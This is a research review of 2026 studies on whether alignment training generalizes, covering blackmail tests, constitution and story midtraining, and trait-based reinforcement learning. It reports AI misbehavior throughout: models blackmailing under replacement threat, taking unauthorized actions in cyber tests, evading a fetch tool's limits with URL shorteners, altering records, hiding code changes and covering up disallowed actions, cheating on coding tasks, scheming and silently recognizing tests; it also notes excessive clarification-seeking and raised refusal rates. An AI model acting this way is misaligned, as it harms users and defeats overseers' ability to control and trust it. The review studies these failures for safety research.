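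### Unused tools and reinforcement learning

Adding variety to existing safety training also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of callable tools to reinforcement learning exercises in which a user makes a harmful request or attempts a jailbreak. They did not change the user's messages. No exercise required the tools, and a human user was always present, unlike in the blackmail tests.

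Models trained on a mixture that included these exercises improved faster on the three tests. The report's introduction calls the reduction in misalignment substantial, but its detailed results call it "small but significant". The researchers changed the tools and system prompts together, so the gain may not come from the tools alone.

The effect makes sense if the model had learned to apply its safety habits only in plain chats. Before this change, tool descriptions would have appeared in training mostly with ordinary tasks such as coding, and rarely with a request the model should refuse. The model could then have treated tools as a sign that safety was not at issue. Dubiński and colleagues saw a similar limit on misbehavior, when harmless examples from other contexts taught a model to misbehave only in certain ones.

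To test whether gains from training on constitution documents last, the researchers applied reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness to four versions of a small Claude model. One version had received only ordinary fine-tuning. The other three had been trained on constitution documents and then on one of three datasets: ordinary chats, high-quality safety examples or answers about the model's values. The versions that did better before reinforcement learning still did better afterward on the misalignment tests, the questions about the constitution and the audit.

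This is a fairly easy test of persistence, because the reinforcement learning rewarded good behavior. Training on coding or other tasks might reward a model for exploiting flaws in how its work is graded, which could undo some of the gains. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit such flaws.

### Different failures after a perfect score

According to the companion post, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Scores from models that weren't trained on near-copies of the test are stronger evidence of generalization than Haiku 4.5's, though newer models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of the scenario.

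Claude models have since misbehaved in other ways. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude models had taken unauthorized actions against real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to weak operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second problem is close to what the blackmail tests measure, because the models had to choose between completing a task and avoiding harm. But the setting was technical, with no personal victim like Kyle, and the testers had turned off the usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

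Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, got around token or fee requirements for data, and used URL shorteners to evade a web-fetching tool's limits. In a follow-up to the original blackmail research, Anthropic's alignment blog describes AI agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript in simulated workplaces.

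In these cases, a perfect score on the blackmail test did not rule out related failures. The newer training may still have had a broader benefit, because the same models might have behaved worse without it, and they are more capable and work more independently than Sonnet 4 did.

Targeted training can be effective against a well-defined failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026) had Claude agents develop training methods against ten failures, one at a time, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used for development, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that a fix can still work on a different test or model, but it does not show that training against deception would also reduce sycophancy.

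Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December that Claude and other AI systems had engaged in "notable instances of unwanted behavior", including attempts to cover up disallowed actions (*Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey 2026). The team studies what happens inside models and has helped investigate Claude's real incidents. Lindsey gives such behavior as one reason the team now concentrates on research that can help with safety soon, and adds that developers need to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Anthropic had published *Teaching Claude Why* seven months earlier, which suggests that the better training methods have not solved the problem in practice.

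### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for signs of this in a model's activations. They trained one network to describe an activation vector in words and a second to reconstruct the vector from that description, which is possible only if the description contains useful information about the vector. When they applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so in its responses.

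Training on near-copies of the test scenarios could make the problem worse. A model trained on thousands of scenarios in which an AI is threatened and learns a secret it could use for blackmail may learn to recognize that pattern and behave well only when it appears. This would explain a low blackmail rate with no improvement on the audit, but so would ordinary narrow learning. Advice data seems less likely to teach a model to recognize the tests, because the requests in it look more like normal use.

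Recognizing that a scenario is fictional can also make a model behave worse. Kutasov and colleagues think that Sonnet 4 treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story, in which readers might expect the AI to fight back. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs could lower the blackmail rate by changing how the model expects such stories to go. It is harder to tell whether this training would also change what an agent does with a real company's emails. A model's expectations about stories and its behavior in real settings may be closely connected if models learn about AIs largely from fiction, but a fictional test alone can't show this.

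### The debate over broader training sets

One response is to include more kinds of decisions and settings in safety training, an idea people have debated in an online forum. Supporters want developers to train models directly on the decisions that matter most, such as whether to evade human control, and to vary the surrounding details widely. Otherwise, developers have to hope that good behavior in small everyday tasks will extend to situations with much higher stakes. Even a small proportion of these high-stakes examples might help, with little harm to the rest of training.

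Critics point to Sonnet 4.5, whose developers trained it on important decisions. Some participants think this mainly made the model better at noticing tests. Supporters reply that the training examples may have been too few and too similar, and therefore easy to recognize. The results on unused tools partly support this reply, since more varied system prompts and tool descriptions helped there even though the users' messages stayed the same.

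Varied training examples may not prevent different failures, because nobody knows which kinds of variety matter. A model might represent honesty in general separately from honesty when someone can check. Training examples usually come from situations where someone can check, so they would fit both representations, and adding more subjects or formats would not separate the two. Other parts of training can also work against the examples, for instance by rewarding a model for finishing a task no matter how it does so.

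Broader training also leaves fewer situations for testing whether good behavior generalizes. If a developer adds blackmail, sabotage and evasion of oversight to the training data, good behavior in those situations is no longer evidence that the model will behave well in new ones. Kutasov and colleagues kept the blackmail scenarios out of their advice and document data partly for this reason. A developer who follows their approach has to deliberately leave some serious failures out of training.

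## Do principles and traits taught in one domain carry to others?

If a developer keeps blackmail and sabotage out of training so that they can still serve as tests, the model has to learn to behave well in those situations from other training. Researchers tried two main approaches in 2026. One trained the model on documents about how AIs behave, or should behave, before fine-tuning it. The other rewarded traits such as honesty in conversations about ordinary subjects. Training on documents worked very well in one project and hardly at all in another. Rewarding traits improved results on most of the tests in a third project.

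### Explaining the values first

A model spec is a document describing how a model should behave. Developers usually fine-tune a model on conversations that follow the spec and hope that it picks up the principles behind them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues added a midtraining stage, between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons for it.

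In a small experiment, Li and colleagues used documents to give two copies of Llama 3.1-8B different explanations for the same preference, cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents linked it to a belief in affordable products, the other to pro-American values. They then trained both copies on the same chats about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper and more accessible items in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The chats fit both values, and the documents determined which one each copy learned.

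Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats generalized less well. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents also had to present the preference as a result of the value. Including both in the same training data wasn't enough.

The main safety test used scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail test, with harmful options such as leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only short chats without tools. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action, in percent. The middle column is a baseline modeled on the supervised stage of deliberative alignment.

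| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

The behavior carried over from chats to an agent with tools, which is a large change of situation, but the moral subject changed much less. Li and colleagues wrote this spec to give guidance on self-preservation, including why fear of termination can distort judgment, and in the tests the model faces the threat of replacement. Anthropic's advice data had the same limitation.

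The advantage also shrank with more fine-tuning. With the documents, Qwen3-32B needed only about a tenth as many fine-tuning examples with reasoning to reach a given level of safety. But with enough examples, fine-tuning alone also came close to zero misalignment, so only a harder test could show whether the documents still helped.

Li and colleagues then compared three specs with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one split them into many subrules. Both additions reduced misalignment, but explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm, for instance by treating its own deletion as an irreversible action that the rule forbids. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

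Other researchers found the method hard to reproduce on a larger commercial model. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind adapted it to Gemini 3 Flash in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026). Fine-tuning on chats about difficult advice improved the model's results on all four of the team's safety tests, which included agent tasks and long conversations with a user who has delusions. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents improved results on most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts. Early versions of the model could list the intended traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

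The team also produced a clear case of spurious transfer. To teach the model to take an appropriate amount of initiative, they wrote examples in which it asked users to clarify vague requests. The model then asked for clarification of everything, even "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but the dataset had too few in which the right response was to answer directly.

### Stories about well-behaved AIs

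In an earlier project, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used documents to change what a model expects AIs to do. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. They generated news articles, research papers and science fiction in which an AI faces a choice, picks the aligned or the misaligned option, and has some reason for avoiding the other. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

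The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. For 2,671 of them, Tice and colleagues generated documents about similar scenarios, averaging about 2,800 per question for each kind of AI. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from textbook material. The table shows how often the pretrained models chose the misaligned action, in percent.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
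|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Aligned AIs added | 9 | 6 |

Training on documents about aligned AIs worked just as well on questions that had no matching documents as on questions that did. But those questions had the same two-option format and covered the same kinds of risk, such as deception and power-seeking, so they were fairly close to the training data.

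Most of the benefit remained after later fine-tuning on instructions and on pairs of better and worse answers. When asked in the system prompt to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on aligned stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, the stories did not protect models against emergent misalignment. The later training also did not include the reinforcement learning that developers use to build reasoning models.

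### The same stories before reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) filled that gap. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained the first on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs, about 340 million tokens (words or parts of words), the second on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't hide or strengthen the effect of the documents.

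On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the model with aligned stories did best of the three and the one with misaligned stories did worst, as expected, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. They were smaller still on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold in seven chat tests. The two models trained on stories got similar scores on five of them. On the other two, the model trained on aligned stories blackmailed less, but the one trained on misaligned stories behaved better on a benchmark about long-term human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model trained without stories on every chat test. On the agent tests, which gave the models chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

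Surprisingly, stories about bad AIs could improve a model's behavior. OpenAI's researchers suggest that stories of either kind make the model more aware of alignment failures, which could help it learn good behavior later. Tice and colleagues had earlier found, similarly, that after fine-tuning, their model trained on stories about misaligned AIs chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Neither team tested the explanation directly.

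### Rewarding traits in ordinary conversations

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used reinforcement learning on generated conversations, with no special documents. They listed 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and caution about serious downsides, and chose 12 domains, such as health, law, education and engineering. A language model wrote each conversation by combining a trait with a domain. For truthfulness and health, the user might make an unsupported medical claim that a good answer would correct. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer, which determined the reward.

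These conversations made up 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run, and the rest was standard. The baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on standard data. The trait-trained model scored higher than the baseline on 44 of 53 tests that did not come from the trait dataset, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

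To test transfer between domains, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model whose 5% share of trait conversations covered only health. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests. It avoided cheating on 40.0% of impossible coding tasks, compared with 13.6% for the baseline, and scored 0.663 rather than 0.595 for avoiding deception in written reasoning. A small gain on a test of general misalignment, from 0.840 to 0.877, could have been chance. They also did the reverse, removing health and science from the trait conversations, and that model still improved on health and mental health tests by about as much as the model trained on every domain.

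The improvement depended on what was rewarded. With the original rewards, Jagadeesh and colleagues' model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests. When they kept the full set of trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead, it did not improve significantly on any of them, so extra exposure to conversations about difficult situations can't explain the result.

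Some of the improvement came from refusals. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. On everyday requests, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. The next table gives refusal rates for several tests, then average scores (higher is better) on the requests that neither model refused.

| Test | Refusals (%) | Score without refusals |
|---|---|---|
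| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 3.4 → 1.7 | 0.145 → 0.364 |
| Medical questions | 0.7 → 8.5 | 0.338 → 0.417 |
| Deceptive use of tools | 14.5 → 30.6 | 0.050 → 0.122 |
| General misalignment | 13.7 → 17.1 | 0.858 → 0.881 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model spec | 13.5 → 24.1 | 0.792 → 0.808 |
| Scheming | 27.3 → 37.4 | 0.549 → 0.551 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5 → 17.7 | 0.613 → 0.610 |

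Jagadeesh and colleagues report an average gain of 0.110 across 20 tests, excluding refusals. But seven of those tests measured the trained traits themselves. On the other 13, the average gain was about 0.06, and scores barely changed on two of the tests that matter most to a safety team, scheming and deception in written reasoning. The large gain on coding tasks is better evidence of transfer, because the model refused fewer of them than the baseline did.

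A model might also score well because it has learned to recognize tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests used real user data, which makes them harder to recognize. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, though the average gain was only 3.6 points.

### Resistance to harmful prompts and training

Jagadeesh and colleagues also measured persistence, their term for how well good behavior holds up when someone tries to undo it. On five health and mental health tests, an instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score from 0.395 to 0.144 and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to be a careful medical adviser helped both models about equally, so trait training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

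They then fine-tuned models on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment. The trait-trained model still got worse at medicine, losing 0.31 points on one health test, while a comparison model lost 0.35. But the damage spread much less. The trait-trained model's score on general questions about its goals and behavior fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the other model.

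Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the resistance could come from reinforcement learning in general, because the comparison model had not been through any. They did not test what happens if the trait-trained model is then trained on ordinary tasks without trait conversations, which would be the closest equivalent to OpenAI's March experiment with stories.

### Documents without matching behavior

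Whether training included examples of the desired behavior could explain much of the disagreement over documents. Li and colleagues followed their documents with examples of the model behaving as the spec describes, and neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to the combined result. OpenAI's March experiment had no such examples. It was a harder test because stories alone had to produce good behavior after training on other tasks. The amount of text is a less likely explanation, since Li and colleagues used only 41 million tokens of documents in experiments that varied the amount of fine-tuning, though OpenAI's researchers say that 340 million tokens might have been too few for their model.

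Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found more evidence that the two stages need to match. In about 10% of the pretraining documents, they inserted short first-person comments by a character who judges the text according to a constitution. They then fine-tuned the model on chats in which the assistant expressed the same character. The benefits shrank when they used the same prompts with ordinary answers, because the model had learned the character but did not connect it as strongly with the assistant.

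Their experiment also suggests that timing matters. They trained models with 3 billion weights on the same comments, either throughout pretraining or only near the end, then fine-tuned both the same way. Adding the comments near the end was enough to make the model resist jailbreaks, but its choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas improved only when the comments appeared throughout pretraining. One such dilemma was whether an AI should report fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. On these dilemmas, training throughout beat training near the end by about 4 percentage points in a smaller model with less pretraining and 19 points in the larger one.

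Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that late stories worked almost as well as early ones. After fine-tuning, their models chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time with stories added at the end and 13.2% with stories throughout. Their questions resembled the training documents more closely than Minder and colleagues' dilemmas resembled the comments. Late training may therefore be enough for familiar situations but not for new ones, though the two projects differ in too many other ways to be sure.

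### What later training can undo

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small Llama model on about 3,000 documents that associated concern for animals with good outcomes. The model scored 77% on a test of compassion toward animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers, and it became more compassionate toward humans too. Its advantage over the other model disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. The original comparison was uneven, because the documents supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers.

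In September, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reported a more controlled test, using an invented job in which the model assigns crews to trading ships. The model can either follow a charter of fairness rules or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers first trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the cheapest price pointed to the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. As with the cheese, the documents determined which rule the model learned from examples that fit both equally well.

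The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones where the right answer was the cheapest crew but the charter required a different one. After that, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

The size of this change is less surprising than it looks. Treat the model as weighing two hypotheses about what its job is:

P(charter | examples) / P(profit | examples) = [P(charter) / P(profit)] × [P(examples | charter) / P(examples | profit)]

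The ambiguous assignments are equally likely under both hypotheses, so any number of them would leave the odds set by the documents unchanged. Suppose those odds are 9 to 1 for the charter, and that a dispatcher of either kind departs from its rule 10% of the time. One example that favors profit then multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.9, which makes them even. A second makes them 9 to 1 for profit. Neural networks don't update this neatly, but the calculation shows why a few informative examples can outweigh many uninformative ones.

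The result still matters for developers, because real training data probably contains some examples that reward the wrong motive. Ordinary questioning might not reveal the problem, since the model that had switched to profit still showed knowledge of the charter and expressed a preference for following rules about as often as the model that hadn't.

The training method also mattered. Training a Gemma model on charter documents raised its rate of charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control when the next step was supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, but by only 8 points when it was reinforcement learning without written reasoning. In a version where the model reasoned before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew. This supports the idea that reasoning training weakened the effect of the stories in OpenAI's experiment. The advantage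 from Anthropic's constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded good behavior.

### Stories or reasons?

Another possibility is that Li and colleagues' documents worked because they explained values, whereas the stories mostly showed what AIs did. The cheese experiment and the drop in misused safety rules both suggest that explanations help a model interpret examples. But the contrast is less sharp than this. Tice and colleagues' stories also included reasons for avoiding the other option, and Anthropic reduced blackmail with a mixture of constitution documents and positive stories. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents had a strong effect before further training, even though they avoided moral instructions and presented concern for animals as part of competent work.

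Baines and colleagues found that demonstrations inside documents matter too. They fine-tuned models on correct assignments that involved only five of the charter's seven clauses, then tested the other two. Charter documents raised the rate at which models followed the two missing clauses, from 19% to 53% for GLM and from 26% to 37% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed dispatchers applying the two clauses with descriptions of the clauses. Describing a clause is not quite the same as giving reasons for it, and most of the results come from one training run per condition in a fictional setting. Still, the results make it doubtful that explanation alone can teach behavior that a developer cannot demonstrate anywhere.

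### How far the tests were from the training data

The distance between training and test material explains the pattern within OpenAI's March experiment, where the stories had less effect on chats than on questions similar to the training material, and less still on agent tasks. It explains less well why trait training had different results. Both projects used impossible coding tasks, which have little in common with either science fiction or conversations about health. Yet training on the stories made no consistent difference on the agent tests, while training on the health conversations nearly tripled the rate at which the model avoided cheating.

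Tests that look different can still depend on the same trait. A model that learns not to overstate medical evidence may also be less willing to present a cheat as a solution. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for such links by comparing the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests. The average correlation between tests was only 0.107, though still higher than chance would produce. A single underlying factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% in shuffled data. Alignment in these models therefore seems to depend partly on one shared factor but mostly on many separate ones, and training on 15 traits may have worked broadly because it covered several of them at once. The health-only model was trained on a narrower range of subjects, but its conversations could still call for many of the same traits.

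### An experiment to separate the explanations

Baines and colleagues came closest to separating these explanations because they varied the documents, the examples and the training method within one setting. An experiment on real safety behavior could start with one pretrained model and one set of values. Some copies would train on stories about AIs that act on those values, some on the same amount of text explaining the values, and some on neither. Each kind of copy would then go through two separate reinforcement learning runs, making six in total. One run would use only math and coding, and the other would also include health conversations, making up 5% of the data, in which the model is rewarded for showing the values. Researchers would test every model before and after reinforcement learning, on questions close to the documents, on chats about other subjects and on agent tasks.

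These hypotheses predict different results. If giving reasons matters most, explanations should work better than stories even when the reinforcement learning includes no health conversations. If documents work only alongside training on matching behavior, both kinds should do little without the health conversations and add to their effect with them. If reinforcement learning erases what the models learned from the documents, the models should do well on agent tasks before it and lose that advantage afterward. If the main problem is how far agent tasks are from the training material, the documents should already fail on those tasks before reinforcement learning.

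A version that needs fewer resources would reuse the starting models from OpenAI's March experiment and add health conversations to their reasoning training. It could not compare stories with explanations, but it would show whether stories that had no average effect on agent tasks become useful once training also rewards the model for acting on them.
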